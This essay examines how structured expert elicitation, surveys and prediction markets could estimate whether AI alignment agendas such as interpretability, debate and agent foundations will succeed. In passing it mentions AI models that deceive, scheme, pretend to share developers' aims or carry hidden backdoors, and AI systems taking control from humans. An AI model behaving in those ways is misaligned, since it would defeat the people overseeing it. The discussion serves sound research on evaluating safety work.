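# Structured expert elicitation for judging whether alignment agendas can succeed

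## What is structured expert elicitation, and why use it on alignment agendas?

Structured expert elicitation is a family of formal procedures for getting probabilities from experts, testing how well they judge uncertainty, and combining their answers into one estimate. Engineers and regulators use it when a decision depends on a quantity that nobody can measure in time, such as the chance that a flood defence fails or the health effects of a reactor accident. *TU Delft expert judgment data base* (Cooke and Goossens, 2008) reviews 45 panels run with one version of the method, covering about 67,000 probability distributions from 521 experts on subjects from volcanoes to bank risk.

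The dispute over how to align advanced AI shares some of these features. Specialists disagree about which plans will work, people are putting money and careers into them now, and the outcome is still in the future.

### What an alignment agenda is

An alignment agenda is a line of research with a stated route to making advanced AI systems act as intended. There are dozens of these agendas. Arb Research, which reviews the field every year, gives most entries in its catalogue a "theory of change", an account of how the work would make AI safer if it went well. Three examples show how different agendas can be.

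Interpretability researchers try to understand a model's internal workings. The most ambitious version involves breaking a neural network into components, describing what each one computes, and checking the description by intervening on the network. According to Arb Research's catalogue, a full circuit diagram could let researchers predict what a model will do in new situations and safely change its goals. Two prominent teams have since moved away from that ambition. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith and colleagues, 2025) described a pivot at Google DeepMind from reverse-engineering to problems that bear more directly on safety. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reported a similar shift at Anthropic towards work likely to help immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

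Debate is a way to supervise AI systems whose work people can no longer check unaided. Two systems argue opposite sides of a question in front of a weaker judge, in the hope that false claims are harder to defend than to expose. Resolution, a nonprofit launched in June 2026 by researchers from the UK's AI Security Institute and the research group Timaeus, seeks mathematical guarantees for such methods. A guarantee would show that, given enough training time and data, a training protocol converges to a tolerably low chance of unsafe behaviour. Resolution aims to prove this only under simplifying assumptions about training, not for real neural networks. It also warns that debate could fail outright if practical training never reaches the safe equilibrium, even though one exists.

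The third example is the mathematical theory of agents, usually called agent foundations. Its researchers want a theory of minds that would let engineers reason precisely about a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) after it has learned a great deal and modified itself. Current projects cover the nature of concepts, trust between agents, and the foundations of game theory. In *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*, Gillen says he thinks the work he is joining, like most AI safety work, is unlikely to be very useful if superintelligence comes soon.

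So "will it succeed?" means something different for each of the three agendas. For interpretability, success might mean a tool that catches deception; for debate, a theorem together with a training run that behaves as the theorem predicts; and for agent foundations, a new set of concepts that other people build on.

### Who wants the odds

Resolution calls its programme a portfolio of bets, "all of which could fail". Somebody has to decide how much money to put into each. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, has committed the most so far. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, the grant consists of a $108 million base and $52 million that depends on hiring and computing needs, and it was confirmed six weeks after the first conversation. Resolution expects that much more philanthropic money may follow from the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's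 stock-market listing.

Governments have placed bets too. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran the £30 million Alignment Project, and AISI's *Learning Theory* describes one of the project's research areas, the study of how training shapes a model's behaviour in new settings. Inside the laboratories, decisions like the two interpretability pivots depend partly on how likely full reverse-engineering is to work, and by when. Individual researchers face the same choice with less information. In *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships*, Garg describes reviewing the projects on offer at four training programmes while looking for a job in the field, and coming to see each as a bet by the senior researcher who proposed it.

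The odds these people have to work with are mostly informal. In February 2026 Anthropic set itself the goal of building an internal method for finding holes in its misuse safeguards, one at least as good as the combined efforts of the outsiders it pays to look for them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company had "moderate confidence" of getting there by January 2027, and that it finished in October 2026. Was that a good forecast? Nobody can say, because "moderate confidence" fits 55% about as well as it fits 85%. (The goal concerned safeguards against misuse and not an alignment agenda, but a laboratory could describe its hopes for an agenda in the same words.)

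In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, a set of notes for a strategy summit, Chen (2026) asks for a numerical estimate of the chance that the leading AI companies lose most of their value within two years. About five people commented on the notes. One replied that the chance was "not that low", cited a 10% estimate from the AI model Claude, and said they would have guessed higher.

Even a public debate between prominent researchers can produce very little to calculate with. In an August 2026 debate, Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to work on alignment, said that aligning superintelligence is roughly beyond the reach of current human institutions (gustaf, *Transcript*, 2026). Geoffrey Irving, Resolution's chief scientist, showed strong disagreement by how high he held his hand, a signal the two had agreed on to find out quickly where they differed. The method was sensible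 for that purpose, but it didn't give funders a number they could use in a budget.

### What the structure adds

O'Hagan (2019), in *Expert Knowledge Elicitation*, explains why polling experts or putting them in a room is not enough. Answers to a casual question depend on how it is asked. He asked people on his training courses for the probability that more than 8 million people in England and Wales were Muslim, and for the probability that more than 2 million were. About ninety people answered the questions in each order. Those who saw the 8 million question first gave higher probabilities, on average, to both questions, because the first number they saw raised their estimates, an effect psychologists call anchoring.

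In committees, junior members also defer to senior ones, forceful speakers sway the group whether or not they know the most, and quiet specialists go unheard. The wish to agree can make the group more certain than its members have reason to be.

Structured elicitation replaces both with a procedure. The organisers define each question tightly enough that a later reader could tell which answer was right, and they announce the rule for combining answers before collecting them. The experts state their uncertainty as probabilities or ranges, write down their reasons, and answer test questions. Not every version has all of these parts. The plain Delphi method and many of its descendants don't test the experts. Roger Cooke's classical model mainly adds the test, and it weights experts by their results.

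Fixing the rule in advance is central to Cooke and Goossens's account. They distinguish three goals a study might have. A census reports the spread of opinion in a field, which can mean giving an outlier on a panel of five a weight of 1/100 instead of 1/5 if hardly anyone else shares the outlier's view. A political consensus gives each interest group its share of influence. Cooke and Goossens favor the third goal, which they call rational consensus, where the parties commit to a method before they know what it will produce. Nobody has to adopt the result as a personal belief, but anyone who rejects it afterwards must show that the method broke some requirement of scientific practice.

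Elicitation therefore does not aim for agreement among the experts. Cooke and Goossens argue that experts come to agree through science itself, and that an elicitation cannot produce that agreement early. This makes elicitation more practical for alignment, since a procedure that required Yudkowsky and Irving to agree would probably never finish.

### From Delphi to nuclear risk

The procedures come mainly from two sources, the Delphi method and nuclear safety studies. Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American policy institute, developed Delphi in the 1950s. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) describes a process in which experts first give probability estimates and written reasons independently, a facilitator circulates an anonymous summary, and the experts revise their answers over further rounds. Serious reactor accidents are too rare to estimate their frequency from past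 cases, so the nuclear risk studies of the 1970s relied heavily on expert opinion. By 1990, an American study of five nuclear plants, NUREG-1150, had drawn on several hundred experts over several years to estimate hundreds of quantities. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) count the joint European and American nuclear work that followed in the 1990s among the highlights of the classical model's use. Lorenz and Fritz say a three-round Delphi study takes three to four months, two to three times as long as the six weeks Coefficient Giving took to settle its grant to Resolution.

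### How to tell whether an expert's probabilities are any good

Calibration is how closely a forecaster's stated probabilities match how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster calls events 80% likely, about 80% of them happen. A forecaster is overconfident when their probabilities are more extreme, or their ranges narrower, than the results justify.

The Brier score puts a number on the quality of a set of forecasts. It is the average squared gap between each stated probability and the outcome, with 1 for an event that happened and 0 for one that did not, so lower is better. Take an expert who makes ten forecasts at 80%, of which six come true. Each of the six has a gap of 0.2, which squares to 0.04. Each of the four misses has a gap of 0.8, which squares to 0.64. The score is

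(6 × 0.04 + 4 × 0.64) / 10 = 0.28.

Somebody who knew nothing and answered 50% every time would have scored 0.25, which is better. If eight of the ten had come true, as the expert's probabilities implied, the expert would have scored 0.16.

Ten questions are too few, though, to tell whether the expert was overconfident or unlucky. If the events were independent and each really had an 80% chance, six or fewer would still come true about one time in eight. Good calibration also doesn't guarantee informative forecasts. An expert who had said 60% for all ten events would have been perfectly calibrated but would have scored 0.24, hardly better than ignorance, because the forecasts did not distinguish the six events that happened from the four that didn't.

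O'Hagan reports studies of overconfidence in which people gave ranges they were 95% sure contained the true value, but perhaps as few as 65% of the ranges did. The researchers may have caused part of this gap, since people who write quizzes tend to pick surprising facts. Another part seems to come from the difficulty of thinking about small probabilities. O'Hagan asked another group how long a taxi ride to Heathrow might take. Some had to give a time they were 95% sure the trip would not exceed, and others a time they were "almost sure" it would not exceed. People's first answers averaged about 90 minutes with both wordings. The sample was small, but this suggests that people were giving a "very likely" range whatever probability the question specified.

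Tests in experts' own fields are more informative than quiz facts, which are a poor guide to how specialists perform at work. Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert Elicitation*, looked at 33 applications of the classical model between 2006 and March 2015. Fewer than a third of the individual experts were statistically accurate. Knowing a subject is evidently a different skill from knowing how much one knows about it, and there is no obvious reason to expect alignment researchers to be an exception.

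### Seed questions and target questions

A test of this kind needs target questions, whose answers the organisers want but don't have, and seed questions from the same field, whose answers they know or soon will. In one of the Dutch studies, a property investor wanted forecasts of the rents on its own buildings, so those rents were the targets. The seeds were quarterly office rent indices for large Dutch cities. The analysts weighted the experts' forecasts for the buildings according to how well each expert had done on the indices, and a year later they could compare those forecasts with the actual rents.

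Most targets cannot be checked like that, which is why people ask experts about them. Cooke and Goossens place expert judgment between two extremes. A panel on the speed of light is unnecessary because physicists have measured it, while a panel on the habits of a god would have no measurements to draw on. Questions like the toxicity of a chemical to humans fall in between. Researchers will not run that experiment on humans, but they have run it on other species, and the animal results can serve as seeds.

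Some existing research could provide good seed questions for a panel judging whether an alignment agenda can succeed. Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) describes an experiment in which Claude, working autonomously, trained models to do better on benchmarks for ten categories of failure. It improved the results in all ten without degrading the models' capabilities. An organiser could have asked a panel beforehand how many of the ten would improve. But the target question is whether an agenda can succeed in systems that do not exist yet, and the same announcement calls measuring the success of alignment research "enormously challenging".

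In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, writing as evhub (2025), considers most current language models pretty well aligned but remains very worried about future ones. If he is right, an expert could have an excellent record on questions about today's models and still misjudge whether an agenda will work on future ones. Resolution's researchers have a similar worry about the AI systems themselves, that good behaviour in situations developers control may not carry over to situations they cannot easily control.

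The wait for an answer makes this worse. The property investor had its answer after a year and could hire better forecasters. For an agenda meant to keep a superintelligence in check, the decisive evidence may arrive only after somebody has built one. If the agenda has failed, it will be too late to redirect the funding, and possibly too late to do anything else. People trust structured elicitation because of its results on questions with known answers, but the most important answer here may stay unknown until it is no longer useful.

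Some checks are still possible when nobody can observe the quantity being estimated. Lorenz and Fritz, who run Delphi panels made up of language models, test whether the estimates are accurate on similar quantities with known values, and whether they move in the right direction when the panel sees more evidence. Failing either test rules an estimator out, but how much passing should reassure anyone depends on how similar the known quantities really were. Rae and Alexander, in *Forecasts or fortune-telling*, raise the same worry about safety analysis in general, where experts, multiple opinions and formal techniques all increase people's confidence in a result, whether or not they make it more accurate.

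Cooke and Goossens hold that if an organiser cannot find seed questions whose results bear on the target, the study cannot reach rational consensus and should settle for a census of opinion or a political compromise.

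## What judgments of alignment agendas already exist?

Most published judgments of alignment agendas are censuses in Cooke and Goossens's sense, meaning that they record what people in the field think and weight every respondent equally. The rest are prediction markets and forecasting questions, which produce numbers that can be scored later.

### A survey of 105 research areas

The most detailed survey is *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025), from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. It divided technical research on AI reliability and security into 105 areas. Between December 2024 and March 2025, the team invited 515 researchers to rate these areas, and 53 did. Many of the invited researchers had written papers that the survey cited as examples of the areas. Respondents rated only the areas they knew, which produced 546 assessments, or about five per area.

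Respondents rated their agreement with two statements about each area on a five-point scale. The first, on importance, was that solving the area's core problems and applying the solutions would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI (more than 100 deaths, or more than $10 billion in economic damage). The second, on tractability, was that about $10 million of extra investment over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. O'Brien and colleagues averaged the answers to each statement and multiplied the two averages to get a "promise score", with a maximum of 25. They ranked 76 areas, leaving out 29 that had fewer than three ratings on either statement.

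The table below shows the five highest-rated areas, the three lowest-rated, and the ones closest to interpretability, debate and agent foundations. The number of raters is in brackets.

| Rank | Area | Promise | Importance | Tractability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Emergence and task-specific scaling patterns | 21.25 | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) |
| 2 | Tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers | 20.22 | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) |
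| 3 | Tests for deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 20.19 | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) |
| 4 | Oversight and monitoring of AI agents | 19.70 | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) |
| 5 | Tests of hacking ability | 19.13 | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) |
| 13 | Validating and applying interpretability methods | 17.50 | 4.38 (8) | 4.00 (7) |
| 32 | Debate | 14.35 | 4.10 (10) | 3.50 (10) |
| 53 | Decision theory and rational agency | 11.84 | 3.70 (10) | 3.20 (10) |
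| 59 | Embedded agency | 10.96 | 3.55 (11) | 3.09 (11) |
| 60 | Feature and circuit analysis | 10.86 | 3.43 (7) | 3.17 (6) |
| 74 | Double descent and overparameterization | 6.67 | 2.00 (3) | 3.33 (3) |
| 75 | Implicit bias of optimization algorithms | 6.22 | 2.67 (3) | 2.33 (3) |
| 76 | Optimization and loss landscape analysis | 4.67 | 2.00 (3) | 2.33 (3) |

The top-ranked area is about forecasting which new abilities will appear as models grow. Most of the others near the top involve testing models for dangerous abilities or monitoring what they do. The bottom three belong to the mathematical theory of how neural networks learn. Agent foundations, represented here by decision theory and embedded agency (how an agent can reason about a world it is part of), ranks in the lower half.

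Both ends of the ranking depend on very few respondents. Three rated the importance of the top area, and all of them gave it a 5. If one had given it a 4, its promise score would have been 19.83 and it would have come third. Each of the bottom three areas also had three raters. The same three people probably rated all three of those areas, because respondents first picked a broad category and then saw every area inside it.

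This also means that different people rated different areas, so an area could rank higher or lower depending on how generous its specialists were. O'Brien and colleagues hoped that any favouritism would be fairly even if everybody rated their own speciality, but they couldn't check because the responses were anonymous. They found that 52 of the 53 respondents rated at least one area 4 or higher on both statements, and they call this a strong signal for funders. The signal is weaker if people were mostly rating the work they had chosen to do.

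Some interpretability areas ranked high and others low. "Validating and applying interpretability methods" came 13th and was among the five areas with the least disagreement. "Feature and circuit analysis", which is close to full reverse-engineering, came 60th and had the second-highest disagreement. Its importance ratings had a variance of 2.95, so they typically fell about 1.7 points from their average on a scale that spans only four points. That average, 3.43, is a little above neutral, but with so much spread it probably reflects the views of few of the seven raters.

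Google DeepMind and Anthropic later pivoted in the direction this ranking favoured. That doesn't make the ranking a successful forecast, because nobody had asked the raters to predict what the laboratories would do, and a laboratory can drop an approach that would have worked.

### Why a rating is not a probability

The survey's wording limits it more than its small sample does. The importance statement assumes that researchers have already solved the area's problems, and the tractability statement is about progress over two years, which can fall well short of a solution. Neither measures the chance that an agenda succeeds. One expert might give full reverse-engineering of neural networks a 2% chance and another 40%, and both could tick the same two boxes.

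A promise score multiplies two levels of agreement, which are numbered by convention, so it only resembles an expected value, which multiplies the chance of success by what success would be worth. If O'Brien and colleagues had numbered the five answers from 0 to 4 instead of 1 to 5, supply-chain integrity, in 41st place, would have dropped below adversarial training based on a model's outputs, in 42nd. The ranking would have stayed broadly the same. But a funder couldn't use debate's score of 14.35 to decide whether debate deserves $5 million or $50 million.

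The choice of a $10 million, two-year budget matters more. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that it puts slow or expensive research at a disadvantage, and they separately list the areas that respondents thought were important but hard to advance on that budget. Access control for AI systems had the largest gap, scoring 4.75 for importance and 2.75 for tractability. Eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to report what it knows even when its training gives it an incentive not to, scored 4.25 and 3.25. Agent foundations is the sort of research that a two-year window would penalise, but its importance scores were also middling, so the window can't be the whole explanation.

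O'Brien and colleagues describe their results as directional and as one piece of evidence among many, which seems right. The survey is good evidence that in early 2025 a group of specialists favoured testing and monitoring over theory, but it contains no estimate of how likely any of this work is to make advanced AI safe.

### What researchers think of the field, and of each other

An older survey covers fewer directions but more people. AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* reports answers from about 125 alignment researchers in early 2024. AE Studio, a software company that also does alignment research, recruited them almost entirely through posts on two online forums and gave $40 to charity per participant. To qualify, researchers had to be working on a grant at the time. Most were under 30 and only about 40% had been in the field for two years or more,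 although 18% said they led or helped lead an alignment organisation.

The respondents rated broad groups of research directions on a five-point scale from "very unpromising" to "very promising". They rated evaluations and interpretability highest, followed by what AE Studio calls prosaic approaches, such as eliminating deception, editing models and making their goals more robust. They rated plans to have AI solve alignment lower, and gave the lowest ratings to theoretical work, including provably safe designs and corrigibility (the study of AI systems that let people correct them or turn them off).

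That ranking reflects the state of the field in early 2024, when getting AI to do alignment research was mostly a plan. By 2026, Anthropic was publishing results from experiments that Claude had run on its own. People disagree about whether this makes the approach more promising, but anyone rating it now would be rating something different.

Respondents generally did not think that alignment research was on track to solve the problem before artificial general intelligence arrived, or that existing agendas covered the plausible approaches well. AE Studio, which itself works on neglected approaches, takes this as support for funding them. That inference is reasonable, but a field that is behind could equally need more effort on its best existing ideas, or more time. More than 60% of respondents supported pausing or dramatically slowing AI development.

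AE Studio also asked the researchers to predict their colleagues' answers, and they predicted the ranking of research directions very well. AE Studio describes this as being well calibrated, but it is calibration about opinions. People who read the same papers and apply to the same funders can learn what their colleagues find exciting without learning whether any of it will work. If the whole field overrated interpretability in 2024, a respondent who predicted that enthusiasm perfectly would still have received a perfect score.

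Respondents predicted their colleagues' opinions with mixed accuracy. They wrongly thought that most colleagues expected artificial general intelligence within five years. They also thought the community saw alignment research and advancing AI's capabilities as incompatible, when it leaned fairly strongly the other way. And they underestimated how hopeful their colleagues were about making significant progress on alignment before artificial general intelligence. The group was pessimistic about solving alignment but fairly optimistic about making significant progress on it. Those views are compatible, and a questionnaire with only one of the two statements would have given a misleading picture of how optimistic the field was.

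AE Studio also found that researchers' scores on the survey's personality tests predicted their positions on alignment questions better than chance. For example, people who placed less value on distant rewards were slightly more favorable toward theoretical work. The correlation was 0.19, which accounts for less than 4% of the variation between people, and AE Studio tested many possible relationships, so a few would look significant by luck. Still, the result is a reason to check expert opinion against other kinds of evidence.

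Other surveys give probabilities, but not for whether particular agendas will succeed. In 2021 Rob Bensinger, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, surveyed people working on long-term risks from AI and received 44 replies. He asked how likely the future was to lose most of its potential value because humanity had done too little technical safety research, and how likely it was to lose that value because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them intended. Someone who thinks every current agenda is hopeless but the problem is fairly easy could answer 30% to either question, and so could someone who thinks the problem is very hard but one agenda is excellent.

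A survey of AI safety leaders has a similar gap. In February 2026, before that year's Summit on Existential Security, the organisers polled attendees, 59 of whom allowed their answers to be shared. The leaders gave probabilities for catastrophe and dates for the arrival of artificial general intelligence. For funding, they rated whether each kind of risk should get more or fewer resources "on the current margin", on a scale from −2 to +2. The average for misaligned AI taking power was −0.14, a slight lean towards fewer resources. Respondents who put even odds on artificial general intelligence by 2032 leaned towards spending more on this risk, while those with later dates leaned fairly strongly towards spending less.

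Another question let respondents pick up to three sub-fields most in need of significantly more money. Only 15% chose technical AI safety research, which ranked tenth of fourteen. They may have had little faith in the technical agendas, or thought the agendas already had enough money. They may also have thought the field lacked talent more than money, which was a common view at the summit.

Critics made two complaints about this survey that matter for any future panel. The first was that some respondents may have taken "on the current margin" to mean dividing a fixed budget, so that more for one area meant less for another, while others may have voted to expand everything. The second was that attendees could read one another's memos before answering, though the organisers replied that many had probably filled in the survey before reading them. A Delphi study would remove this uncertainty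 because participants answer the first round independently.

### Play-money markets on named agendas

Prediction markets avoid some of these problems because each needs a yes-or-no question and a date. On Manifold, where people trade with play money called mana, a YES share pays out if the answer is yes and is worthless otherwise. If a share costs 13% of its payout, a trader who believes the chance of yes is 25% can expect to gain by buying, which pushes the price up. The price therefore works as a rough probability, as long as traders with better information keep trading.

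In 2022 John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, complained that nearly all prediction markets on AI were about when powerful AI would arrive, which did little to help him decide what to work on. He wanted markets on research itself. In response, a trader known as tailcalled opened markets that October on whether tailcalled would think, four years later, that each of several programmes had achieved something important. The table gives the prices and numbers of traders shown on the page *Markets by tailcalled* in June 2026.

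| Programme | Aim | Price | Traders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain-Like AGI | Making AI safe if it works in ways similar to the human brain | 22% | 20 |
| Natural Abstractions | Finding simple concepts that any intelligent system would arrive at | 13% | 31 |
| Shard Theory | Explaining how training builds up values in people and AI systems | 14% | 22 |
| Infrabayesianism | A theory of learning for agents that cannot model their whole environment | 10% | 22 |

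A later market of the same kind covered Belief State Geometry, which studies how language models represent inferences about the source of their data. It stood at 24% with 24 traders.

The deadline for the four markets was 20 October 2026. No report of tailcalled's verdicts had appeared by early December, so the June prices are the latest figures available.

Those prices add up to 0.59, so the traders expected tailcalled to credit fewer than one of the four programmes with anything important. When the markets opened, somebody had added up gut feelings about each programme's sub-directions and arrived at about 2.2 expected findings. The two numbers don't measure quite the same thing, since one programme could produce several findings. Even so, the gap is wide, and the prices can't show whether it comes from disappointing research, a stricter idea of what "important" means, or a poor guess in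 2022.

### When one person decides

One market's title begins *Will tailcalled think that the Natural Abstractions alignment research program has achieved something important*, so traders have to predict tailcalled's opinion. In the description, tailcalled promises to review the programme and probably to ask some respected alignment researchers for advice, unless the answer is obvious. Tailcalled names two advisers, one of whom is Wentworth, the programme's founder. Tailcalled also admits that their sense of which proposals are viable might be wrong, and explains that the programme seemed to have slowed down or got stuck when the market opened.

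One trader offered to bet 15,000 mana on NO at 38%, or 50,000 at 50%, but first wanted a short talk with tailcalled about their current feelings on the subject. This was sensible because tailcalled judges the market, and talking to the judge could help a bettor more than spending the same time on the research.

A small piece of algebra shows how much the judge matters. Let p be the chance that the programme really has achieved something important. Let a be the chance that the judge says YES if it has, and b the chance that the judge says YES if it hasn't. A well-informed price would be

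price = a × p + b × (1 − p).

If the judge recognises real achievements 80% of the time and wrongly credits a failed programme 5% of the time, the June price of 13% gives a p of about 11%. If the judge wrongly credits a failed programme 10% of the time, p is about 4%. These error rates are invented, but nobody knows the real ones, and a modest change in them cuts the estimate by more than half. The estimate is even less reliable at lower prices, because the judge's possible mistakes may account for more of the price.

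By June 2026, only about four months were left. Most of the work that tailcalled would review must already have been public, so much of the remaining uncertainty was probably about tailcalled's opinion of it. The price had fallen from 27% in September 2024 to 13%. Some fall was natural as time ran out, and it is hard to infer more from the drop.

Another commenter on the Natural Abstractions market asked whether it would count if Wentworth's work showed that a different approach was better. tailcalled replied that pointing to a good new direction would be an important achievement, but that an unrelated change of direction might not be. That seems fair, though it leaves one person to decide afterwards where the agenda ended.

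Traders also had little at stake. Someone who had helped subsidise the market wrote that the subsidy might have been a mistake because nobody seemed to respond to it. They considered pushing the price to an extreme "just to see if anyone is even paying attention".

*Prediction Markets Are Accurate* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports on a study of about a million resolved questions from four platforms, including Manifold and the forecasting site Metaculus. The forecasts were well calibrated overall but had systematic errors in some highly consequential areas. The study measured how well forecasts matched the official answers, so a market on tailcalled's opinion could be perfectly calibrated about that opinion and still be wrong about natural abstractions. A result averaged over a million questions is also weak evidence for the accuracy of a market with 22 traders.

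One market of this sort has finished. Traders in Manifold's *In 2025, will I believe that aligning automated AI research AI should...* bet on whether its author would come to think that the field should concentrate on aligning AI systems that do AI research. It stood at 53% in September 2024 with 18 traders, and later resolved NO. A single NO after a price of 53% doesn't show that the traders forecast poorly, and it reveals little about the research priority beyond one person's opinion of it.

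### Tighter rules, and what they reward

Other market authors have tried to define success. Manifold's *Will OpenAI's Superalignment project produce a significant breakthrough in alignment research before 2027?* concerned the team OpenAI set up to find out how to align superintelligence. Its author required a breakthrough about as significant for alignment as the Transformer, the design behind modern language models, had been for deep learning. Examples included predicting from a model's weights how its goals would go wrong in unfamiliar situations, and detecting a language model that only pretended to share its developers' aims. The author admitted the standard was subjective and promised not to bet.

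The rules also said the market would resolve NO if the team dissolved or substantially reorganised before announcing a breakthrough. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, and the market resolved NO on 17 May, two and a half years before it was due to close. The 163 traders had been betting partly on alignment research and partly on OpenAI's internal politics. Jan Leike, one of the team's two leaders, left for Anthropic and did similar work there, so the agenda continued after the team was disbanded.

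Manifold's *Will ARC's Heuristic Arguments research substantially advance AI alignment before 2027?* handles this better. ARC, the Alignment Research Center, wants a formal theory of arguments that are sound enough to rely on without being proofs, and hopes to use it to tell why a model makes a particular prediction. Outcomes that would count as YES include a scalable method for spotting when a model behaves normally for abnormal reasons, a large AI lab publicly making the theory central to part of its research, and a public statement from Paul Christiano, ARC's founder, that the research had substantially advanced alignment. A method that works on toy examples but misses hidden backdoors in Llama 2, a language model from 2023, would count as NO.

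Under those rules, the agenda can fail to meet its own goals and still get a YES if work it inspired leads to a real advance. The three sets of rules therefore treat a change of direction differently. tailcalled might credit it, the ARC market's author would credit it if it led to a real advance, and the Superalignment market's author treated a reorganised team as a failure. Differences between the three prices would therefore partly reflect the rules, not just how promising each agenda looked.

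The ARC market is the most carefully worded but has had hardly any trading. In September 2025 it stood at 26%, with five traders and a total of 51 mana. It is due to resolve on 1 January 2027.

*AI Safety Research Futarchy* sets up conditional markets on proposed projects for a mentorship programme in Cambridge. Before the research starts, people bet play money on what each project would achieve if it went ahead. The organisers would then choose the projects with the best predicted results, and they hope to extend the idea to grants and whole agendas. This suits a student project, which ends soon and produces work that people can examine. An agenda may take fifteen years, so traders would wait a long time for their bets to resolve. The organisers also cancel the bets on projects they reject, so nobody finds out whether those projects would have done better.

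In *A New Kind of Prediction Market for Science*, Klett (2026) sees settlement as the main obstacle to markets on abstract scientific questions, because no single event decides the answer. The economist Robin Hanson had suggested settling such markets by scientific consensus, but Klett doubts that a young field like AI safety could organise one, or that its opinions would be trustworthy enough. He proposes contracts on ideas that never expire, alongside ordinary markets on the results of experiments. Researchers could profit from knowing their own results, but they would have to commit in advance to betting those profits for or against the wider idea, depending on what the experiment showed. The price of the idea would then follow the expected direction of future evidence. The scheme is so far only a proposal, and its contracts on ideas would have no final settlement against which to check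 whether traders were right.

### Forecasts of what experts will say

Metaculus' *What percentage of AI alignment experts surveyed in 2029 will consider alignment...* (2025) collects forecasts from a group rather than a single judge. Forecasters predict what percentage of those experts will call the techniques of the day sufficient. The question opened in January 2025 and is due to resolve in January 2030. The latest available median, from July 2025, is 30.6%, based on 33 forecasters. The middle half of their combined forecast ran from 15.8% to 51.5%.

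The 31% is a forecast of the share of experts who will say in 2029 that alignment will be good enough, not the probability that it will be. If those experts are well informed, a share of 30% might mean that the techniques are probably not sufficient. But it could also mean that the techniques work for the systems that exist then, and that seven in ten experts are worried about the next ones.

The median had been 23.6% in January with 14 forecasters and 29.8% in March with 25. The rise may reflect news about alignment or the arrival of new forecasters. With so few people, newcomers can shift the median by several points even if nobody changes their mind.

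Asking a group in 2029 is better than asking tailcalled because one person's tastes matter less, but the answer will still be an opinion. AE Studio's respondents misjudged their colleagues' current views on several points, and the Metaculus forecasters have to predict the views of a group of experts five years ahead, some of whom have probably not joined the field yet.

### No panel that tests its experts

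None of these surveys weighted respondents by their results on seed questions. Neither did smaller efforts such as the forum polls in *Community Polls on Alignment Controversies* (2026), which measure how far readers agree with general claims. There is no known performance-weighted elicitation on alignment agendas, but a funder may have run one privately, or one may appear in a report that few people have noticed.

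The markets reward accuracy to a limited extent, since traders who are often right end up with more mana to bet. But a trader can win a lot of mana on elections and sports and then bet it on Infrabayesianism, and you can't tell from the price whether that has happened.

O'Brien and colleagues used a free-text box to collect respondents' suggestions for which indicators would best measure progress in each area they rated. An organiser could turn the clearest suggestions into questions with checkable answers, put them to the same 53 people, and find out which of them predicted their own field's progress well.

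## What exactly should the experts be asked?

Suppose an organiser asks ten specialists how likely debate is to succeed as an alignment agenda, and wants to score their forecasts in 2032. To calculate a Brier score, the organiser must record the outcome as 1 for success or 0 for failure. If by then researchers have proved a theorem about debate, one laboratory has tried the method and dropped it, and there has been no AI catastrophe, a reasonable person could record either number.

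The trouble starts well before 2032, though, because experts can interpret the question differently. Two experts who agree on every fact about debate could answer 70% and 10% because one was thinking of the theorem and the other of whether humanity survives, and their average of 40% wouldn't be an estimate of anything. Two others might both answer 30% while disagreeing about almost everything. People who opened prediction markets on named agendas each avoided this problem by choosing their own resolution rule, which makes the markets' prices hard to compare.

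### Four meanings of success

People use "success" to mean four things: researchers reach the technical goal they set themselves, their method works on the most capable AI systems of the day, developers adopt it, or the work makes catastrophe less likely than if nobody had done it.

An agenda can achieve the later of these outcomes without the earlier ones. Debate might work well on the most capable models even if nobody proves why. Developers might adopt a method because it is cheap and makes their products more pleasant to use, whether or not it would catch a model that was deceiving them. Even failed research could lower the risk, if developers stopped relying on debate after a proof that it can't handle some kinds of dishonesty. A partial success could raise the risk if it gave a company the confidence to release a system it would otherwise have held back.

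Funders presumably care most about the effect on the chance of catastrophe, but nobody can score a forecast of that effect. Suppose an expert puts the chance of catastrophe at 12% without any work on debate and 10% with it. We will observe only one of those two cases, and a single outcome can't distinguish 10% from 12%. The question also needs to define "without it". If funders stopped paying for debate, the researchers would work on something else, and some of them might do more good there, so the fair comparison is with their next-best projects.

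To estimate the effect of funding work on debate, an expert has to compare the chance of catastrophe in a world with the funding to the chance in the same world without it. Comparing the chance of catastrophe if debate works with the chance if it doesn't would credit debate with too much. If debate works, alignment is probably fairly easy, so other methods would work too, and some of the difference in risk would be due to that.

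### What would it mean to solve alignment?

Experts also differ over what goal an agenda should serve. *What is it to solve the alignment problem?* (2025), by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, starts from two goals. One is to avoid a loss of control, where AI systems acting against the intentions of their designers and users become the dominant actors on Earth and humans are sidelined or dead. The other is to gain access to the main benefits of superintelligent AI.

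In Carlsmith's terms, people fail if they lose control. They solve the problem if they build superintelligent agents, keep control, and get the benefits by safely drawing out the agents' most useful abilities. They can also escape failure without solving the problem. They "avoid" it if they don't build such agents, which is the current situation. They "handle" it if they build the agents but can safely use them only for a limited range of tasks, such as research in mathematics.

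If experts are asked whether the world will get to 2035 without losing control to AI, the answer could be yes because an agenda worked or because nobody built a system dangerous enough to test it. The question's rules should therefore state what happens to the forecast if nobody builds such a system. They should also state whether an agenda gets credit for making a superintelligence safe to use on mathematics but nothing else.

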